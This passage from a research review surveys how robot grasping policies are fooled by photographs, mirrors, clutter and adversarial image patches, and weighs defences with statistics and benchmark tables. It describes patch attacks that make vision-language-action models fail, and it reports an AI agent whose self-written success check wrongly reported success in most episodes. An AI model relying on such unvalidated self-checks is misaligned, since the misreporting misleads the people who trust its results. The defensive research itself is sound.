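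The shuffled photograph is the matched control, because it has the same size, position, paper and colours but no longer looks like a mug. If the arm reaches for the photograph in 16 of 20 trials and for the shuffled version in 1 of 20, the mug's appearance is the cause. If it reaches for the shuffled version in 12 of 20, most of the reaching has little to do with the mug's appearance. Trials with an empty table would then show whether the sheet matters at all.

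Every condition should use the same positions on the table. The trials should run in random order, so that changing daylight or a slowly shifting camera doesn't affect one condition more than another. Policies that start from random noise should use the same random seeds in each condition.

Results vary somewhat even when a test is repeated under the same conditions. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran five policies twice from the same starting scenes in the same simulator. The policies' success rates in the two sets of runs had an average correlation of 0.94, and the frequencies of planning and execution failures differed by about 6 percentage points. A 6-point change in failure rate under an illusion may therefore be only variation between runs. Repeating the control condition is an easy way to measure this variation on a particular robot.

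Success rates alone are not enough, and with a flat photograph there is nothing to succeed at. A useful log records whether the gripper approached, closed and lifted, how far apart its fingers were, and where all this happened. When the illusion puts a phantom at a known place, one number can summarize the direction of a miss:

pull = distance from the real object towards the phantom ÷ distance between the two

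The first distance is measured along the straight line from the real object to the phantom. A grasp at the real object has a pull of 0, and a grasp at the phantom has a pull of 1. If a policy is imprecise but not misled by the phantom, the values should scatter around 0.

In mirror tests, researchers need to log the gripper's commanded position as well as its measured one. The glass stops the gripper halfway between the object and its reflection, so the measured pull is at most 0.5, even if the policy aimed exactly at the reflection.

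Before starting, the experimenter should write down the number of trials and what counts as a reach, just as Kopiske and colleagues recorded their plan in advance. Otherwise, the experimenter could easily count a hesitant movement as a reach in one condition but not in another.

### Lessons from a clutter test

*Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) studies clutter, which is a distraction rather than an illusion, but it shows many of these steps in practice. The researchers added 1 to 12 objects, chosen at random from a set of 61, to six simulated tasks, such as picking up a Coke can. They removed any object that would make the instruction ambiguous and excluded scenes where the target was more than half hidden or the gripper couldn't grasp it, so a policy could not fail simply because a scene was impossible.

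They also scored how cluttered each scene was by combining the variation in colour, contrast and orientation in two images, one from the robot's camera and one from above. They sorted the scenes by score and sampled evenly from mild to severe clutter, for a total of 6,000 scenes. An illusion test could vary the strength of the illusion in the same way, for example by making a photograph gradually smaller or blurrier.

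The table gives success rates in percent for the three policies that attempted all six tasks. The last column leaves out successes in which the robot touched one of the added objects.

| Policy | Original scenes | Cluttered scenes | Cluttered, without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74.3 | 48.0 | 10.2 |
| π0 | 71.1 | 47.0 | 9.3 |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7 | 24.0 | 8.4 |

CogACT and π0 had almost the same success rate but failed in different ways. CogACT was better at reaching the target but worse at grasping it. When the gripper never reached the target, Rasouli and colleagues logged how close it came. CogACT's misses were mostly near the target, while some of π0's were more than 50 cm away. Misses that large are probably not just slightly inaccurate grasps, and Rasouli and colleagues take them as a sign that π0 often confuses the target with other objects.

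The main weakness, which the mirror tests share, is that the fall in success mixes visual confusion with physical obstruction. The added objects change the image, but they also get in the arm's way, and the three policies hit them in 68% to 87% of episodes. A flat print of the same clutter under the target would serve as a control, because it would change the image and leave the arm's path clear.

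LIBERO-Plus, a general robustness benchmark, varies the object layout, camera viewpoint, robot's starting pose, instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise. Neither it nor LIBERO-PRO, another such benchmark, includes printed pictures of the target, mirrors or false depth. New lighting might happen to create a misleading shadow, but an average score for lighting wouldn't reveal its effect. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that a policy can resist illusions.

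### How much ten trials can show

Ten trials per condition is common on real robots, and the real-robot mirror tests used ten. Suppose a policy succeeds in 8 of 10 trials with the matched control and in 3 of 10 with the illusion. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate:

limits = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 successes in 10 trials, the interval runs from 49% to 94%, and for 3 in 10, it runs from 11% to 60%. The two intervals overlap, but overlap alone doesn't prove that a difference is due to chance.

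Fisher's exact test compares the two conditions directly. It takes the 11 successes in 20 trials as given and calculates how often random shuffling would divide them at least as unevenly as 8 to 3. The probability is about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold, so a drop from 80% to 30% is only suggestive with ten trials per condition. With 20 trials per condition (16 and 6 successes), the same percentages would give a probability of 0.4%.

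A small test is also likely to miss a real effect. If the true success rates are 80% and 30%, a comparison with ten trials per condition will be significant at the 5% level only about 43% of the time, so "no significant difference" after ten trials is not evidence that a policy resists the illusion.

Matching the trials in pairs, with the same layout and seed in both conditions, can help when some layouts are much harder than others. Only the pairs with different outcomes then count. Even with pairing, the 8-to-3 result would be inconclusive. In the best case, the robot succeeds only in the control condition in five pairs and only with the illusion in none. A split that uneven would occur 6% of the time by chance.

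Showing that a policy is rarely fooled takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that it reaches for a photograph less than 5% of the time, an experimenter needs 59 trials without a reach, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, and repeated runs from one layout often aren't. When LIBERO-PRO moved the objects, π0.5 succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and never on most of the others. Fifty runs of one task would have measured its success rate precisely but shown almost nothing about the other tasks. With 20 trials, it is usually better to use a different position for each.

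Choosing a condition because of its results can also mistake chance for a real effect. Zhang and colleagues looked for small scene changes that make a policy fail. They ran each condition ten times and kept pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. If both conditions in a pair had a true success rate of 50%, chance alone would produce such a gap 26% of the time, so they measured the chosen pairs again with fresh random seeds. Someone who tries many photographs and keeps the most deceptive one should also retest it.

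An illusion can have a statistically significant effect on one policy and not on another even when the two effects are about the same size. Kopiske and colleagues list six early Ebbinghaus studies in which the effect on the grip ranged from 0.95 to 1.6 mm, yet only some of the effects were statistically significant. Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies was therefore about significance rather than size. Comparing two policies requires comparing the sizes of their drops, which takes more trials than measuring either drop alone.

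### Learned world models as test beds

Running hundreds of trials on a real robot takes a long time, so a learned world model is an attractive alternative. It generates video of what should happen when the robot carries out given actions, and a policy can act on the generated images as if they came from cameras. But a world model also learns from appearance, and it can generate video of a grasp that would not happen on the real robot.

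*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared generated video with real recordings. Each world model received the first image of a real episode and the recorded actions, then generated the rest of the video. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated gripper picks it up. The benchmark is well suited to finding such errors because about 40% of the manipulation attempts in the episodes with human operators failed.

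One of its measures is whether the generated image matches the physical outcome of each attempt. A vision-language model checks whether statements about the real outcome, such as "the gripper holds the green cup," are also true of the image. The table gives scores out of 100 for five world models on one robot, the AgiBot G2, over full episodes of about two minutes.

| World model | Correct physical outcome | Position of arms and objects |
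|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 60.3 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 42.1 | 37.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 38.3 | 29.4 |
| DreamDojo | 38.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 33.4 | 25.3 |

GE-Sim 2.0 was by far the best model, and it scored 97 for placing the robot's arms correctly across three camera views. It was better at showing where the arms went than what they picked up, and fruit picking was its weakest task. Shorter tests are safer, since its score for physical outcomes was 72.5 over the first 30 seconds. These scores don't measure how often a model shows a success that did not happen, because it also loses points for showing a failure that did not happen.

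*WorldOracle* fixes the actions in advance. Zhang and colleagues instead let policies act on the generated images, as an illusion test would. They compared seven world models with a conventional simulator on 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes that differed in an object's position, orientation or size. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the success rate changed less in the world model than in the simulator. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees lowered a policy's success rate from 100% to 0% in the simulator, but only two of the seven world models showed any drop, each of 20 percentage points.

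If a world model shrinks the effect of every small change to a scene, a policy may seem to resist a photograph that would fool it in reality. This is a serious problem for illusion tests, which measure the effects of such changes.

A world model could mistake a printed photograph of a mug for a real mug, because it has to infer from the image that the mug is flat. If it was trained on thousands of videos of grippers lifting mugs, it may generate a solid mug rising from the paper. A conventional simulator normally keeps the sheet flat because it calculates contact from the shapes of objects.

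Before relying on a world model, researchers could use the method from *WorldOracle* to check whether it wrongly predicts that a robot can pick up an object shown in a photograph. They would record a real robot closing its gripper on a photograph, give the world model the first frame of the recording and the robot's actions, and see whether the gripper in the generated video comes up empty.

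## Ways to make grasping harder to fool

The best remedy depends on which visual cue is misleading. A depth camera may keep a gripper away from a photograph but do nothing about a reflection. Side effects matter too, because a remedy for a rare illusion can make ordinary grasps less reliable.

### Point clouds with and without colour

A mug printed on paper can't fool a policy that receives only the positions of points, with no colour. The paper raises the table's surface by about a tenth of a millimetre, so the policy gets practically the same input as it would from bare table. Flat stickers with words on them and flat adversarial patches fail for the same reason.

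A policy that uses only depth, however, can't tell a red cup from a green one of the same shape. It also has no other input to correct the depth sensor's errors on glass and mirrors. Software can remove some reflections by discarding points below the tabletop or behind a known wall, but the arm can still hit a mirror that the sensor missed.

In *FP3*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared DP3, a colour-free policy, with a much larger point-cloud policy that keeps colour. The larger policy, also called FP3, has 1.3 billion parameters and uses two depth cameras. Software turns each camera's images into coloured points, places both sets in one coordinate frame, discards everything outside a 1-metre box and keeps 4,000 points per camera. The team pretrained FP3 on 60,000 demonstrations from DROID, a public robot dataset, then fine-tuned it on 80 demonstrations for each of four household tasks.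 The table gives average success rates in percent, with 20 trials per task in each kind of setting.

| Policy | Input | Familiar rooms and objects | New rooms and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | colour images | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| OpenVLA | colour images | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| DP3 | points without colour | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| FP3, no pretraining | coloured points | 30.0 | 1.3 |
| FP3 | coloured points | 95.0 | 82.5 |

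The team then changed one thing at a time in a task where the robot throws away a crumpled piece of paper. Diffusion Policy did worse when the object's colour or the background changed. DP3's success rate stayed about the same under new colours and lighting, as expected, but it was low to begin with (25% on this task). FP3 did best under every change. With random objects around the target, every policy, including FP3, sometimes tried to grasp one of them.

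A smaller version of FP3 gives better evidence about the effect of input type. In new settings, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with point clouds and 11 of 20 with colour images, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. The two versions also used different pretrained encoders, so the improvement may not be due entirely to geometry.

None of this shows how FP3 would respond to a picture, because its experiments did not include a print, although its paper task is almost the same as the one in GP3's print test. FP3 keeps colour, so it could respond to the coloured points of a flat photograph. PointVLA, which also receives both colour and measured geometry, remains the best evidence that such a policy can ignore a picture.

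Point clouds from several cameras also need accurate camera positions. FP3 still worked well after the team moved a camera by about 30 degrees, because software converts the points to the same coordinates if it is given the new position. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that improve robots by writing control programs or by fine-tuning a VLA. The programs used an assumed camera position to convert pixels into positions. When the simulated camera moved but the programs still used the old position, their success rate fell to 9%, while the VLA still succeeded 69% of the time.

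### Geometry from colour images

A policy can also learn about shape from colour images, which avoids the depth sensor's errors but takes more computation. VGGT, the network that GP3's encoder started from, needs 137 milliseconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, or about seven frames per second. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAlign*, trained a much smaller network with 74 million parameters to reproduce VGGT's internal features:

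loss = average over camera views of (1 − cosine similarity between the small network's features and VGGT's)

After this training, the small network replaces VGGT. A layer combines its geometric features with ordinary image features and passes the result to RDT, a policy for two-armed robots. In this layer, the two sets of features adjust each other's strength. Each image patch can then use geometric information from anywhere in the same view.

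The table gives average success rates in percent on four simulated tasks with varied lighting, backgrounds and clutter.

| Policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| RDT with image features only | 14.5 |
| RDT with the small network's features simply added to the input | 18.5 |
| GeoAlign | 24.8 |
| RDT with features from the full VGGT | 27.8 |
| π0 | 24.5 |

GeoAlign succeeded in 99 of 400 episodes (100 per task), compared with 58 for plain RDT, a far larger difference than chance would explain. But π0 did about as well without GeoAlign's extra geometry. GeoAlign processed the images in 38% of the time the full VGGT version took. On two tasks with a real robot, it succeeded in 75% of trials on average.

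GeoAlign's reported tasks test ordinary manipulation, not illusions, and there are two reasons to doubt that it would detect a print. First, VGGT did badly on flat illusions, and a network trained to copy it will probably copy its errors. Second, the copy is least accurate for the wrist cameras, where the average feature distance was 0.129, compared with 0.044 for the main camera, even though a wrist camera close to the table provides the strongest parallax evidence that a picture is flat. GP3 did leave the print in its test alone, but it had extra training on true depth, and GeoAlign's small network did not.

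Other methods reduce computation differently. eVGGT uses a compressed version of VGGT as the policy's main image encoder, and R3DP runs the large network less often and reuses its features between runs. Reusing old features might be risky as the gripper nears the object, because the wrist camera's view changes quickly then.

### Training on misleading scenes

The simplest counterexample is a demonstration in which the demonstrator keeps the arm still while a photograph lies on the table. In the small orange-ball dataset, ten such frames were enough to rule out the policy that relied on colour. A real policy might instead learn to hesitate over anything unusual, so it may be better to put the photograph beside a real mug and have the demonstrator pick up the mug. Reaching for the photograph then raises the loss, and every demonstration still ends in a successful grasp.

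Counterexamples worked well for the depth network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on painted scenes. A grasping policy might improve less, because it could have correct depth information and not use it.

Training on varied ordinary scenes can remove accidental correlations, such as the one between viewpoint and task in Xing and colleagues' experiment. The correlation between looking like a mug and being one would remain, because nearly every mug-shaped thing in ordinary demonstrations is a mug. The amount of variety also matters. Without pretraining, the FP3 policy almost always failed in new settings, even though its 80 demonstrations per task came from eight settings with eight different objects.

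Adversarial training adds optimized patches to the training images. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, used it to retrain only OpenVLA's image encoder, with this loss:

loss = ½ × (new features of clean image − old features of clean image)² + ½ × (new features of patched image − old features of clean image)²

The first term preserves the encoder's ordinary output, and the second trains it to produce the same features with the patch as without it. The team kept optimizing the patch during training and restarted it from random noise every 1,000 steps, so the encoder couldn't just learn to ignore one pattern. The table gives average failure rates in percent across the four LIBERO task sets.

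| Added to the image | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| Patch that disrupts image features | 100.0 | 65.8 |
| Patch that pushes the action far from the correct one | 97.4 | 78.3 |
| Patch that pushes the arm off its correct direction | 97.4 | 61.4 |

Of the patches tested, only the one that disrupts image features was of the kind used in training, so the protection carried over to other attacks. It was far from complete, though, and on the longest tasks the robot still failed at least 87% of the time with any of the optimized patches. The average also understates the drawback for some tasks. With nothing added to the scene, failures rose from 12.0% to 17.3% in the set built around picking up different objects, while they fell in another set.

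The same method would not work for a convincing photograph of a mug. The encoder would have to produce the features of an empty table for the photograph and the features of a mug for a real mug. If the two images are nearly identical, an encoder that receives one image at a time can hardly do this, so it needs another view or measured depth.

### Editing the image before the policy acts

Editing the camera image can help without retraining the policy. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, remove only those irrelevant things that affect the robot's motion. Their method works as follows:

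1. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, receives the first camera image and the instruction, and lists objects and background areas that don't matter to the task. Another network outlines each one in the image.
2. The software blurs one listed object at a time, or adds noise to a background area, and runs the policy on both the original image and the altered one. The region's sensitivity is the average difference between the movements in the policy's two outputs.
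3. If the difference is at least 2 mm for an object or 1 mm for a background area, the software edits that region. It removes an object by filling the gap with plausible background, and it repaints a background area in a neutral colour, trying new colours until the sensitivity is below the limit.
4. The policy receives the edited image and chooses its action.

The team tested this on a real arm in a toy kitchen. Without extra objects in the scene, Octo, a small generalist policy, put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials. Extra objects lowered its success rate by 40 percentage points, and editing restored it. OpenVLA put an eggplant in a pot in every trial without extra objects. Its success rate fell by 40 points with them, and editing recovered 20 to 25 of those points.

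Erasing everything irrelevant did not restore Octo's success rate. Octo's training scenes often contained extra objects, so an image without any may have been less familiar than the original. Testing each region first keeps the editing to a minimum. The edits take about 2 seconds, plus up to 3 seconds for the first query to GPT-4o. In most trials the software chose the regions only once, at the start.

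These were ordinary objects and backgrounds, not illusions. If the task is to pick up a mug, the method would remove a photograph of a mug only if GPT-4o recognized that it was a photograph. If GPT-4o mistook the real mug for a photograph, the method could remove the real mug. A sticker with a word on it seems easier to handle because GPT-4o could list it as irrelevant, although the word might mislead GPT-4o too.

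*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defends against patches without a second model. Its software looks for areas that keep drawing the policy's attention and gives less weight to those where the robot's arm explains that attention. It then tries nine edits on each suspicious area, including painting it grey and blurring it. A good edit draws attention away from the area and makes the policy's next action less uncertain. As a safeguard, a different kind of edit must leave attention on the rest of the scene roughly unchanged. The software stores recent edits and repeats the full search every 20 control steps.

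The table gives OpenVLA's success rates in percent in the LIBERO simulator. The patch is the kind that pushes actions as far as possible from the correct ones.

| Added to the image | All tasks, no defence | All tasks, RECLAIM | Long tasks, no defence | Long tasks, RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Plain grey square | 67.9 | 59.2 | 53.3 | 28.3 |
| Patch with its pixels shuffled | 69.6 | 61.3 | 43.3 | 18.3 |
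| Adversarial patch | 0.0 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 38.3 |

The recovery from zero is impressive, but success on long tasks drops. With nothing added, it fell only from 10 to 6 successes in 20 episodes, which could be chance. With the two harmless squares, it fell from 32 to 17 and from 26 to 11 in 60 episodes, so those drops are probably real. RECLAIM's edits hardly overlapped these squares, which suggests it was altering other parts of the scene.

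The benefit also depends on the policy. On NORA, another VLA, the patch did less damage, and RECLAIM raised success only from 37.1% to 40.1%. RECLAIM also increased the average decision time from 265 to 549 milliseconds, which includes a full search of almost 6 seconds every 20 steps. A simulation can be paused during each search, but a real robot's arm would have to keep stopping.

Waiting to remove a misleading patch is risky because cleaning the image doesn't undo what the robot has already done. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a patch partway through simulated tasks and let OpenVLA-OFT continue with clean images. After the patch had affected five action chunks, or two seconds of motion, the robot could complete only 36.2% of long tasks. In one control, the team disturbed the robot's actions by the same amount but in random directions, and the robot could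 still complete 89.9%. The patch had therefore moved the robot or the objects into situations that were unusually hard to recover from.

Wu and colleagues also trained an add-on to the policy on situations the attack had caused. When the add-on took over one action chunk after the patch began to affect the policy, success rose from 7.7% to 47.4%, even though the patch stayed in view. The gain was much smaller when the add-on took over later.

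### Moving the camera and touching the target

A robot could also shift its wrist camera sideways before lowering the gripper and use parallax to check whether the target rises above the table. This would add perhaps a second or two to each grasp, and it can detect a printed image but not a reflection.

Looking again without moving the camera helps with ordinary mistakes but is less useful against illusions. In SEAR's real-robot tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0% when it looked again before each command and 41.4% when it wrote a program in advance. In at least 9 of 25 episodes, it used a new image to notice and correct a mistake. A typical episode took 12.8 minutes of robot time when it looked again before each command, compared with 3.8 minutes when it wrote a program in advance. Claude Fable 5.1 gained nothing from looking again, apparently because it still wrote scripts for almost every command.

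Touch can detect some things that cameras miss. A robot can check for a 6 cm ball by slowly lowering its closed fingers, which should touch a real ball 6 cm above the table but will reach the table if the ball is only a printed image. Fingers that reach for a reflected mug hit the glass first. However, the check is slow, and a light paper ball may roll away before the robot measures any force.

For mirrors, Liu and colleagues found that a written hint in the instruction did not consistently help. They point to a more promising result from UMI, a system that uses small side mirrors to give a gripper's camera extra views, where correcting the mirrored views could improve performance. However, UMI's mirrors are in known positions, and a household robot would have to find a mirror before it could correct for it.

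### What the gripper's width can reveal

Wang and colleagues examined simulated episodes in which the policy had recorded the distance between the gripper's fingers after each close. The fingers had closed with nothing between them in 78% of the failures, compared with 18% of the successes. If a check marks every episode with an empty close, the share it marks is:

marked = 0.78 × failure rate + 0.18 × (1 − failure rate)

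In these simulated tasks, Claude Opus 5's programs failed 32.0% of the time when the model could reuse skills from earlier tasks, and GPT-5.6-sol's programs failed 53.1% of the time without such skills. The table shows the formula's results for 1,000 episodes at these failure rates and at 5%, which a well-tested robot might achieve.

| Failure rate | Failures caught | Failures missed | Successes marked | Share of marks that are failures |
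|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 39 | 11 | 171 | 19% |
| 32.0% | 250 | 70 | 122 | 67% |
| 53.1% | 414 | 117 | 84 | 83% |

With a reliable robot, most of the marked episodes would be successes. But the first row is only a rough guide, because the two percentages combine many policies and tasks, and a more reliable robot would probably have fewer empty closes.

A successful episode may be marked correctly, because the gripper may have closed on air once before the policy tried again and succeeded. Marking a successful episode does little harm if the robot responds to an empty close by trying again. If it gives up instead, it loses 122 successes per 1,000 episodes at the 32% failure rate.

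Retrying a grasp helps only if something changes between attempts. DexVLA kept reaching for the photo on the conveyor belt, and closing its gripper on nothing would not have shown it where to reach next. A better response is to record that the location is empty, move the camera and choose another target. Some policies can't even make a simple second attempt. When the robots tested by Yang and colleagues missed the crumpled paper, only OpenVLA and FP3 made sensible new attempts, while the others hovered nearby.

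How much this check helps depends on the policy. On the mirrored tabletop, VPP2 made an empty grasp in nearly every episode, so a width check after each lift could have caught almost all its failures. It could have caught at most 18 of WALL-OSS's 32 failures and at most 8 of Awomo-0.5's 33. Checking as soon as the fingers close might catch more of Awomo-0.5's failures, because its gripper closed without lifting in 28 episodes.

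A width check can't show that the gripper has the right object, so the simulated household robot that picked up a knife because of a sticker would have passed. Thin objects are also a problem, because the fingers close almost as far on a sheet of card as they do on nothing.

A bad check can also be worse than none. One of SEAR's agents wrote a test for whether it had placed an object correctly, based on 16 episodes. Only three of those episodes were failures, and all three involved no movement. The test later reported success in 699 episodes and was wrong in 91% of them. Because the program stopped whenever the test reported success, 637 episodes ended without another grasp attempt. That run scored 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs without the test scored 15.5% and 23.6%. A check based on gripper width is harder to get wrong in this way, but the experimenter should still set its threshold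 using both real grasps and deliberate misses.

### Remedies compared

In this table, "tested" means a measured result, "argued" means a prediction based on how the remedy works, and "unknown" means neither is available. The false-depth column covers errors in sensed or estimated depth.

| Remedy | Flat picture | False depth | Mirror | Adversarial patch | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points without colour | Argued: helps | Argued: no help | Argued: no help unless software removes the reflected points | Argued: helps if the patch is flat | Argued: helps |
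| Colour plus measured depth | Tested: helped PointVLA | Tested: missing depth can hurt | Argued: no help | Unknown | Unknown |
| Geometry from colour images | Tested: helped GP3 | Tested on depth maps only: VGGT did badly on glass | Argued: no help | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training on misleading examples | Argued: helps if the input shows flatness | Tested on depth maps only: helped | Unknown | Tested: partial help | Unknown |
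| More varied ordinary scenes | Argued: little help | Unknown | Argued: little help | Unknown | Unknown |
| Editing the image | Unknown | Argued: no help with sensor errors | Unknown | Tested: helped OpenVLA, hardly helped NORA | Argued: may help |
| Moving the camera | Argued: helps | Argued: may expose inconsistent depth | Argued: no help | Unknown | Unknown |
| Touching the target | Argued: helps | Argued: helps | Argued: detects the glass | Unknown | Argued: no help if a real object is there |
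| Checking the gripper's width | Argued: detects the empty grasp | Argued: detects a close on air | Argued: depends on the policy | Argued: detects a close on air | Argued: misses a wrong object |
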